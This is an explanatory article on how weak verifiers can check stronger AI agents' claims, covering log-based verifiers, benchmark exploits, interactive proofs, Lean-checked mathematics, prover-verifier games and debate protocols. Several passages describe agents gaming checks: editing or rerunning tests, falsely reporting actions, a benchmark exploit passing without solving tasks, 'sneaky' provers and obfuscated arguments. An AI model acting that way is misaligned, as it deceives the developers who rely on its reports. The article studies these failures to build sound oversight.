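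Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 such assistant sessions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, 94% of the criteria that Sauron marked as unmet were also unmet according to the human graders, and Sauron found 97% of the criteria that the graders marked as unmet. The best competing system, which could inspect the final state but not the log, scored 90% and 94% on the same two measures. In a second experiment, the researchers planted faults in sessions and paired each faulty session with a clean one. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty sessions and 2% of the clean ones.

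Access to the log explained only part of this result, and a verifier with both records still has to compare them. When Sanayei and colleagues gave the full log to the competing system, it caught 74% of the faults and raised false alarms in 7% of the clean sessions. It did especially badly when an agent's action had silently failed to change anything, flagging clean sessions slightly more often than faulty ones, while Sauron separated the two perfectly.

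In the experiments, giving Sauron's investigator the entire log instead of letting it read selectively tripled the cost and improved its score by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selective reading saves less when the verifier has to rule something out. On TRAIL, a collection of logs with errors marked by annotators, Sauron had to decide whether each log was free of 21 kinds of error, which can require reading all of it. Sauron cost about twice as much on this task as competing methods with the same model, but it was also more accurate. A developer who wants to confirm that an agent never touched the tests should expect a similar expense.

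The 97% detection rate does not establish soundness, because the researchers planted these faults from templates and, as with FaithDetector, no agent had learned to evade the verifier.

### Requirements that the evidence cannot settle

A verifier that chooses its own checks can still choose ones that its evidence cannot support. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for checking programs that a coding agent writes before anyone has attempted the task. The agent can explore the starting environment, but the checker will run later, on whatever an attempt leaves behind. Veritas therefore begins by listing exactly what the checker will receive. Every check must rest on something in the list, and if nothing there can show whether a requirement was met, the checker must declare that requirement unchecked rather than invent a substitute.

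When comparing the environment before and after the attempt can settle whether a requirement was met, the result overrides the log of messages and actions. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the booking database will show whether it did. In one customer-service task, an ordinary coding agent wrote a checker that accepted a run because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation. The database contained no record of an identity check, and the checker Veritas produced rejected the run.

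Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured how often the checkers agreed with benchmarks' official verdicts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as an error. Among eight systems using the same model, Veritas had the highest agreement on all four benchmarks that tested results by running code. It scored 0.787 on the customer-service benchmark, compared with 0.726 for the next best system, and 0.720 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.693. These leads are modest and come from single runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's coding tool did better than Veritas on all three code-running benchmarks for which the paper compares them.

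The list of evidence accounted for only part of the improvement. Without it, agreement on the customer-service benchmark fell from 0.787 to 0.726. When the researchers instead removed general rules for writing checkers, such as accepting correct answers in an unexpected form, agreement fell to 0.250 because the checkers rejected too many correct attempts. Even the full system was too strict on Terminal-Bench, where its checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

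Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, apply similar ideas to agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. In their system, TaskVM, a user lists the facts that should change and the facts that must stay the same. If the task is to postpone a briefing, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. The agent cannot mark its own task as complete. A separate model call, which does not share the agent's conversation or reasoning, checks both lists against new screenshots. It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent cannot take credit for something that was already true.

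The list of protected facts replaces the open-ended claim "breaks nothing else" with a set of specific claims, but it covers only facts that the user thought to include and that the screen can show.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. The direct agent often stopped before its updates were saved, while the planning agent sometimes changed neighbouring fields. TaskVM's three-task lead over the direct agent could easily be due to chance, and it took about 2.2 times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, so the verifier may share the agent's blind spots even though it does not share its reasoning.

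Yang, Pu and colleagues then had 37 people supervise recorded runs through either TaskVM or a chat window. Average trust was 5.54 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat window, although the agent's recorded behaviour was the same in both. People answered 84.8% of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73.3% without it, but few participants could be compared directly, and the difference was not statistically reliable. TaskVM clearly increased people's confidence in the agent, but how much it improved their understanding of what the agent had done is uncertain.

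### Who must produce the log

All these methods depend on records that the agent has not falsified. Cai and colleagues describe each exhibit as an unalterable fact, which is reasonable for an agent that can only tap, swipe and type on a phone while other software keeps the log. But a coding agent can run commands and edit files, so it may be able to change the log or the program that writes it. The developer therefore needs software outside the agent's reach to record every command, its full output and the version of the code it ran on.

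An accurate log can still contain misleading test results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and trusted the output. A log of those runs would correctly show that every test passed. To avoid this, the developer should apply the patch to a clean copy of the program and run the tests with tools that the patch cannot alter.

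The verifier also must not take its standard of correctness from the agent. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and deliver the fifth-ranked one. The agent got the ranking wrong, but their verifier accepted its answer after comparing it with the ranking in the agent's log. When a stronger model served as the verifier, the requirements covered only what the log reported and what the delivered file contained, so the model did not check whether the ranking was right. It withheld full approval only because it could not check one of those requirements in the records it had. In a database-recovery task, both models accepted an incorrect result after checking it against the database that the agent had repaired.

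This suggests that the agent can point to the test that demonstrates the fix, since it probably knows best where to look, while the developer's software runs that test several times on clean copies of the old and new code. The software should also run the whole test suite and list every file that differs from the original, without relying on the agent to say which results or files matter. That list would show an edited test in the delivered code, but not a test that the agent changed and later restored, or a leaked solution that it read. The developer must therefore keep the full log and search it for such actions.

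Even a complete log covers only what the agent did through the logged tools. If the agent had seen the published fix during training and reproduced it from memory, the log would show only that it wrote the correct code.

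## Which claims can a stronger agent prove to a weak verifier on its own?

A log can mislead when the agent picks the entries or influences what they record. But for some claims, an agent can supply evidence that is equally good no matter who produced it or how many failed attempts came before it. One example is the claim that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Testing the primes in order takes 23 divisions to find a factor, 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, and it would prove the claim just as well if the agent had guessed or copied it.

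NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a verifier can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Finding the certificate may take exponentially long. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares such a certificate to a proof in a book, which the verifier reads without asking the author any questions.

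### Claims about one case and claims about every case

An agent can often give a short proof that something exists by supplying an example. Proving that nothing of a certain kind exists is usually harder, because ruling out one candidate may not rule out the others. If a puzzle consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, one set of choices that solves it proves that it has a solution, but proving that it has none may require ruling out more than a billion sets. Some nonexistence claims still have short proofs. For example, no whole numbers satisfy 6x + 10y = 7, because the left-hand side is always even. Most complexity theorists believe that many other nonexistence claims have no short proof, although nobody has shown this.

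The claim "this fixes the fault" is partly a claim that there is an input on which the old code fails and the new code passes. A test showing this is a certificate for that one input, but the claim that the fault will never return covers every input that might trigger it.

The claim that a change "breaks nothing else" covers every input to the whole program. Even a function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover them all at once. If the agent had only replaced 2 × n with n + n, one line of algebra would show that the result never changes, but most code changes are not that simple.

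### Proving a claim by answering questions

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed interactive proofs in the 1980s. In these proofs, the verifier can question the prover and choose the questions at random. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) sets out their definition, in which the verifier must work in polynomial time, while the prover has unlimited time and memory. The method must be complete and sound, with only a small probability of error in each case.

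Interaction and randomness together greatly extend what a weak verifier can check. In 1992 Adi Shamir completed a proof that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those in a class called PSPACE, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) writes as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. It includes many claims that no counterexample of a given size exists, because a computer can test possible counterexamples one at a time and reuse the same memory. In theory, a single agent can therefore prove such claims to a weak verifier. Theorists have shown that debate can also settle the questions in PSPACE.

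### How sumcheck works

The sumcheck protocol, a central part of the proof that IP = PSPACE, lets an agent prove the total of a long sum without making the verifier add up the terms. For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, with all arithmetic done modulo 13 (keeping only the remainder after division by 13). When x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which total 4.

To prove this total, the agent adds the values of g for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives X + 3X = 4X. The verifier checks that the values of this formula at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 4, then picks a random number from 0 to 12. Suppose it picks 5. The formula gives 4 × 5 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13, so the agent now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 7. It sends a formula for g(5, Y), which the verifier checks in the same way. After a second random choice, the verifier works out one value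 of g for itself.

The table follows an honest agent and one that claims a total of 6.

| Step | Honest agent, total 4 | Dishonest agent, total 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a formula in X | 4X | 6X |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed | 0 + 6 = 6, as claimed |
| Verifier picks 5 and works out the formula | 20, which is 7 | 30, which is 4 |
| Agent sends a formula in Y | 5 + 10Y | 5 + 7Y |
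| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20, which is 7 | 5 + 12 = 17, which is 4 |
| Verifier picks 3 and works out the formula | 35, which is 9 | 26, which is 0 |
| Verifier computes g(5, 3) = 35, which is 9 | Match: accept | No match: reject |

The dishonest agent has to send a false formula in the first round, because the true one adds up to 4 rather than the false total. The verifier accepts only formulas of the form a + bX, and two different formulas of this form agree on at most one of the 13 possible values of X, so the verifier has at most a 1/13 chance of picking a value where the false formula matches the true one. If it does, the agent's next claim is true and the agent can answer honestly for the rest of the proof. Otherwise the agent must defend another false claim in the second round, again with at most a 1/13 chance of success. The verifier therefore accepts the false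 total with probability at most 1/13 + 1/13 = 2/13, or about 15%.

The agent must send each formula before it learns the random number. If it had known that the verifier would pick 5, it could have sent 4 + 11X. Modulo 13, the values of this formula at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 5 is the true one, 7, so the false total would have passed every later check.

A larger modulus makes the protocol much safer. If the prime were 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 13, a false total in this example would survive with a probability of less than one in 10¹⁸. In general, this probability is at most the number of variables times the highest power of any variable, divided by the modulus. The modulus must also be larger than any possible total, because 17 and 4 are equal modulo 13.

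Adding four terms directly would have been easier, but the protocol saves the verifier more and more work as the number of variables grows. With 100 variables, the sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, while the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one value of g.

An agent can use sumcheck to prove that no counterexample exists if someone first turns the claim into algebra. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes xy. Repeating such steps gives a polynomial that equals 1 for each counterexample and 0 for every other input, so its sum over all inputs is the number of counterexamples. The agent then proves that this sum is zero.

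The honest agent still has to know the total, and finding it may take far more computing power than any real system has. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) points to later protocols in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. These protocols cover a narrower range of computations, such as those that many processors working in parallel can finish in few steps.

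Software tools are also starting to use interactive proofs. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a symbolic model checker, a program that checks whether a system can ever break a stated rule.

### Why human judgement is different

In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier computes g(5, 3), even though the original question concerned only zeros and ones. It can do this because g is a polynomial, so it has a value for every pair of numbers. Human judgements don't extend this way. Suppose an agent claims that all the error messages in a program are clear to new users, and x is 0 for one message and 1 for another. A person can judge both messages, but there is no message at x = 5. The agent could construct a polynomial that matches people's judgements of the real messages, but the verifier would need to know those judgements to check it.

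Zhang and colleagues describe research that partly solves the problem by writing a task as a computation that sometimes needs a person's judgement. The protocols treat these judgements as correct by definition and limit how many the verifier needs to catch a false claim. They still require someone to have written down the rest of the task.

When a claim does have mathematical structure, a random check may be simple enough for a person to carry out. To check that two tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, the verifier can pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, so it passes five independent checks at most 1 time in 32. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the full product the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications, while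 each check takes about three million steps. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person could meet the targets they set for both kinds of error with five such checks, but not by spending the same effort on the full multiplication. They assumed, rather than tested, how difficult each task would be for a person.

They also simulated reviews of answers to questions from two expert-level tests, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. One language model defended an answer while another questioned it. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. A follow-up question in English can expose a mistake, but there is usually no known minimum chance that it will.

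Splitting a written argument into steps does not remove this problem. In a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked proofs are the strongest working example of a weak verifier checking a stronger agent. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A program checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The check requires no mathematical insight and works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

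On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. A family can contain several proofs or consequences of the same result, so there are more manuscripts than solved problems.

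Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release come with Lean proofs. It also reports that the day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain mistakes, and readers of those manuscripts still have to check the arguments themselves or wait for experts to do so.

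A proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. That region contains infinitely many points, so calculations at individual points could not establish the result. A valid proof would, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed this one.

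The verifier also doesn't need to see the model's failed attempts or know how many of the 4,000 problems it failed to solve. An agent that keeps trying to prove a false theorem will never get a valid proof, as long as the axioms are consistent and the checker works correctly. By contrast, an agent that reruns an unreliable test can eventually get a pass to show the developer.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

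Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement captures what someone meant. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list, and the agent proves that the output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

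A proof that a code change "breaks nothing else" could fail the developer in the same way. The agent might prove that the new code gives the same output as the old code for every input that the fault did not affect. If the agent defines "affected" too broadly, the proof can be valid even if the change alters behaviour the developer relies on. The proof might also treat numbers as unlimited in size when the program stores them in 64 bits, or leave out the files the program writes.

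Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, and check whether the author has added any axioms, because an extra axiom can assume what needs to be proved. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject and knows what the claim was supposed to mean.

The agent may have written the formal statement as well as the proof. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published 249 pages containing ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says that the model formalised the arguments after finding them. A reader who wants independent assurance has to compare the formal statements with the original problems. The organisers of Lean's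 public benchmark sensibly divide the work by carefully reviewing each new problem statement and using software to check the submitted proofs.

A correct statement with a valid proof can still leave out things readers care about. Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting August results used earlier ideas without proper citation, although OpenAI had initially claimed that the problems had seen no progress in at least a decade. The group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the October release also wants more than formal proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group asked for funding to help researchers understand such results, and that its advice was not an endorsement of the proofs.

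A formal proof could show the developer that the code meets a specification, even if the agent had copied the code. The agent's claim that it did not cheat would remain unproven, but cheating would no longer be a reason to doubt that the code meets the specification. The greater difficulty is that most large programs have no complete specification. Agents may make proofs much easier to write, but people will still have to decide what to prove.

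### Models that learn to prove their answers

A model can give correct answers without being able to prove them. Amit and colleagues studied this gap by training small models with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For example, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. This answer includes the claim that no larger common divisor exists.

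The claim that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 has a short certificate, the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The equation shows that any number dividing both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The verifier only needs to check the equation and confirm that 18 divides both numbers. If both checks pass, the answer is correct, whichever model supplied it.

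Amit and colleagues used two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates correct answers accompanied by proofs that the verifier has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. A model that never produced a valid proof would learn nothing this way, so the researchers began with transcript learning. In another experiment, the examples also included some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors.

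| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not trained to prove answers |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was the most accurate, but its users could not tell which few answers were wrong. After basic transcript learning, 38.5% of all answers were correct but lacked a valid proof, so a user who insisted on proof would have rejected those correct answers.

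The guarantee against false acceptance holds for every pair of numbers and every possible model, but the 96% success rate is an average over numbers like those used in training. If the model does worse on unfamiliar numbers, the user will see more failed proofs but still won't accept a false answer. The guarantee also means that training a model to convince this verifier cannot reward it for a wrong answer.

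This protection depends on someone writing a sound verifier for each kind of problem, and the training methods also require a separate model for each. Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, follows the same basic scheme as their verifier feedback. Many of these training programs compare the model's answer with a known solution or run a set of tests. That can improve the model, but it doesn't provide a proof when the model later faces a problem with no known solution.

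### Training the verifier as well

If nobody can write a sound verifier, developers can try to train one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together. The verifier was trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the more powerful prover was trained to make it answer "yes" whether or not that was correct. One question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. When the image contained one, the prover learned to send its location, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no blue plus sign, the prover sent the most convincing location it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

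Anil and colleagues showed that the result depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the prover sends, so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. If the verifier commits first, without knowing which case it will face, the prover gains by giving real proof whenever the true answer is "yes". In their mathematical model, a stable outcome when the verifier commits first is always a complete and sound checking method. Ordinary training of neural networks may not reach such an outcome.

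OpenAI researchers later applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger prover in two roles, rewarding it for solutions that the verifier scored highly. These solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. They trained the next round's verifier on solutions from the earlier provers in both roles.

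The researchers also trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew so hard to read that people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less reliably. Training with the verifier produced solutions that were much more accurate than the original model's and about as easy to judge. They were still less accurate than those from the model trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

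Training against a small model also helped people, which is encouraging because they had played no part in the training. However, in a pilot study with design problems, people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as the flaws grew subtler.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, new sneaky models trained for 8,000 steps could not fool it after the first round. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until four rounds later. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that their attacks were far from complete, so these results do not show that the verifiers can withstand every strategy.

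*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a more recent theoretical paper, describes how to learn a sound verifier from a finite set of candidates. The bound on how often the verifier wrongly rejects valid reasoning falls as the number of training examples grows, but doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the examples needed for the same bound. Since the number of candidates can be enormous, this may require far more data than anyone has.

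*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned verifier can keep a system reliable when its models propose a solution one step at a time, even if they change their proposals in response to the verifier's earlier verdicts. The result assumes that at least one model always has a reasonable chance of finding a correct next step, and that a trusted source can label steps as correct or incorrect while the verifier is learning. Kirchner and colleagues also needed problems with known answers. A developer could get such labels for small programs with complete specifications, but would have to hope that the verifier's skill carried over to a large program without a complete specification.

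## What does an opponent add in theory?

A developer with neither a full specification nor a reliable trained verifier could use a second model, as capable as the agent, to look for mistakes in the agent's claim. But that model might report a mistake that isn't there, so the developer can't simply trust it either. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making the two models compete. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The game is zero-sum, so each model can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

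Irving and colleagues intended these debates mainly as training. A model debates copies of itself many times, and if honesty is the winning strategy, training should make the model honest. It can then answer questions without a debate. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where that holds.

### How a short debate can test a large argument

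The full argument for a claim may be too long for a judge to read. In a debate, the agent breaks the claim into parts and the opponent chooses one to contest. The agent then breaks down that part, and so on until the judge has a question small enough to answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the method also works for the developer's code. Suppose the developer has eight recorded inputs and the fault affects inputs 2 and 3, so a good change should alter exactly two outputs. The agent claims that its change altered two outputs, but it also altered the output for input 7. The judge has time to run the old and new code on only one input.

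| Round | Agent's claim about altered outputs | Truth | Opponent contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs 1–4: two; inputs 5–8: none | Two and one | Inputs 5–8 |
| 2 | Inputs 5–6: none; inputs 7–8: none | None and one | Inputs 7–8 |
| 3 | Input 7: unaltered; input 8: unaltered | Altered and unaltered | Input 7 |

The judge runs both versions on input 7, sees different outputs and rejects the claim. In each round, the judge only had to check that the agent's two counts added up to the disputed count. If the disputed count is false, at least one of the two must also be false, so an opponent that knows the truth can always contest a false count. An agent whose total is true can give true counts in every round, and it wins whatever the opponent chooses. Each round halves the number of inputs, so it takes ten rounds to get from 1,024 inputs to the single input the judge runs, and twenty to get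 there from about a million.

The agent must state both counts before the opponent chooses, or it could move the error into the half that nobody will examine. Irving and colleagues tested the effect of a similar commitment in a small experiment, in which two debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't have to.

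Sumcheck also reduces a huge sum to one small check, but it requires random numbers and a claim expressed as polynomials. Debate replaces the algebra with an opponent who knows where the error is, so the last step can be any question the judge can answer, including whether an error message is clear to new users.

### What debate could settle with perfect players

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to find out how much a debate could settle in principle. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one agent supplies a proof, the judge can settle questions in NP. If an opponent may reply, the judge can settle whether the agent has a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further turn allows harder questions. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle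 every question in PSPACE, provided both agents play optimally.

A single agent can prove any claim in PSPACE to a weak verifier, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE, so by this measure the opponent adds nothing for purely mathematical questions. It helps when the answer depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem can fail when a computation consults a "black box", something that answers questions but has no known formula, such as a person. Competing agents can still make an efficient check possible, although *How to Avoid Debate* develops methods that let a single agent handle some of these computations too.

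The PSPACE result assumes that both sides play optimally. In the example with eight inputs, the opponent had to know which half contained the false count, and in a harder case finding this out could take exponential time. Irving and colleagues also want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger agent might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Two copies of the same model would be equally matched.

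The other assumption is that the judge decides the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others. A judge could check the logic without knowing what the terms mean, but Irving and colleagues are unsure how reliably people would do this. People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. A mistake at the last step can decide the whole debate, because the judge sees only one path through the argument.

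### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that arose when people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose the agent defends its claim that the change "breaks nothing else" with an argument of 1,000 steps, one for each place where the program uses the changed function. One step is false. The opponent is confident that something broke, because the program's monthly totals no longer add up, but neither model can tell which step is false. If the judge checks one step at random, the chance of finding the false one is 0.1%. A passed check is very weak evidence, as it was with the long list of conference requirements.

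Repeated halving doesn't help when the opponent doesn't know which half to contest. The opponent can truthfully tell the judge that a flaw exists somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which opponent is honest, because nearly every step in the flawed argument is also correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly prove that it has smaller factors without finding any. A dishonest debater could argue that it has no such factors by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent could always tell which one was false only if it could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge might learn to recognise it. However, for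 all the physics questions they were studying, they could build obfuscated arguments that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones.

A debater can create such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. It chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim the same way. After many repetitions, it has either reached a true claim or made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

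Honest experts can also struggle to defend what they know. An expert may recognise a correct answer from long experience, but any argument a layperson could follow might be so long that the expert could not find a mistake in it either. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument must therefore be short or hold unless many of its steps are false. For example, if 200 steps of a 1,000-step argument would have to be false to overturn its conclusion, checking 14 steps at random would have about a 96% chance of finding one of them.

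### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscated arguments by making the agent write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads all of it and names one step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent can always find a false step because no part of the argument is left to fill in later.

They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Suppose a computation takes T steps and sometimes asks for a human judgement, in a question of length l. Their theorem gives a protocol with these costs:

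- An honest debater, on either side, needs time at most proportional to T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.
- The judge needs time at most proportional to l log T.
- The number of human judgements is constant, so it does not grow with T.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins. An argument of a million steps therefore needs no more human judgement than one of a thousand, and the models do the extra reading.

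The protocol also lets the judge or a debater cross-examine a separate copy of a model that has not seen the rest of the debate. The judge can ask the copy for individual entries in the argument instead of reading all of it. The copy isn't told which step is in dispute, so it cannot adjust its answer to protect that step.

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, an agent reviews research on caffeine and learning and must exclude studies with clear flaws. It estimates that three in four people would see a flaw in a particular study. The agent and the opponent then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the argument continues as if the study were flawed. Without this step, an agent could keep choosing plausible but unlikely judgements and reach a conclusion that almost no honest review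 would reach. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the judge asks many people whether the study is flawed and compares their answers with the agent's figure.

This version requires that small changes in the judgements have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K × δ for some number K. The protocol then accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repeating it widens the gap between these probabilities.

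The number of human judgements grows with K² rather than with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. Even when K is 1, the published protocol tests the disputed probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million answers. A tighter proof might reduce that number, but even an ordinary survey would need about 350,000 answers to measure a probability near one half that precisely with 95% confidence.

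The theorem also requires that a complete, human-checkable argument exists and that the agent can write it. Some computations a model can perform may have no such argument of manageable length. The protocol uses human judgements as the standard of truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Making the agent find the error in the odds

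For a code change, a complete argument would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to shorter debates in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The opponent now acts as an "estimator" that assigns probabilities, and no longer has to find the false step. The agent, or "prover", has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

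1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. A random draw from these probabilities gives a set of answers, and a fixed rule works out what they imply for the original claim.
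4. The prover gains if this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named. It loses if the difference is in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until the judge decides a final subclaim directly.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose again that one of 1,000 steps is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can say that the conclusion is false because exactly one step is false, and give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover can make a large gain only by picking the false step. If it picks a true one, the estimate is wrong by just 0.1 percentage points. The opponent can therefore defeat the agent by saying "there is a flaw, but I don't know where", which would not have won the original debate.

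An honest prover must still be able to beat an unreasonably doubtful estimator. The protocol achieves this by giving later payments more weight. Suppose the debate splits a true claim once, and the prover knows the answer to every subclaim. The opening payment has a weight of 1/16, the payment after the split 1/4, and the judge's decision 1. The table shows the prover's expected gain when all the subclaims are true.

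| Estimator's strategy | Opening payment | After the split | After the judge decides | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim and every subclaim probability 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives the claim 0.6, then gives every subclaim 1 | 0.0375 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| Gives the claim 0.6 and lowers the subclaims to match | 0.0375 | 0 | At least 0.1 | At least 0.1375 |

The estimator loses least by telling the truth. If it expresses doubt about the claim but not the subclaims, the prover gains from the inconsistency. If it spreads its doubt over the subclaims to stay consistent, the prover sends the most doubtful subclaim to the judge. The last row works only if lowering the claim's probability by 0.4 forces the estimator to lower at least one subclaim's probability by 0.1 or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability.

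### Why the argument has to be stable

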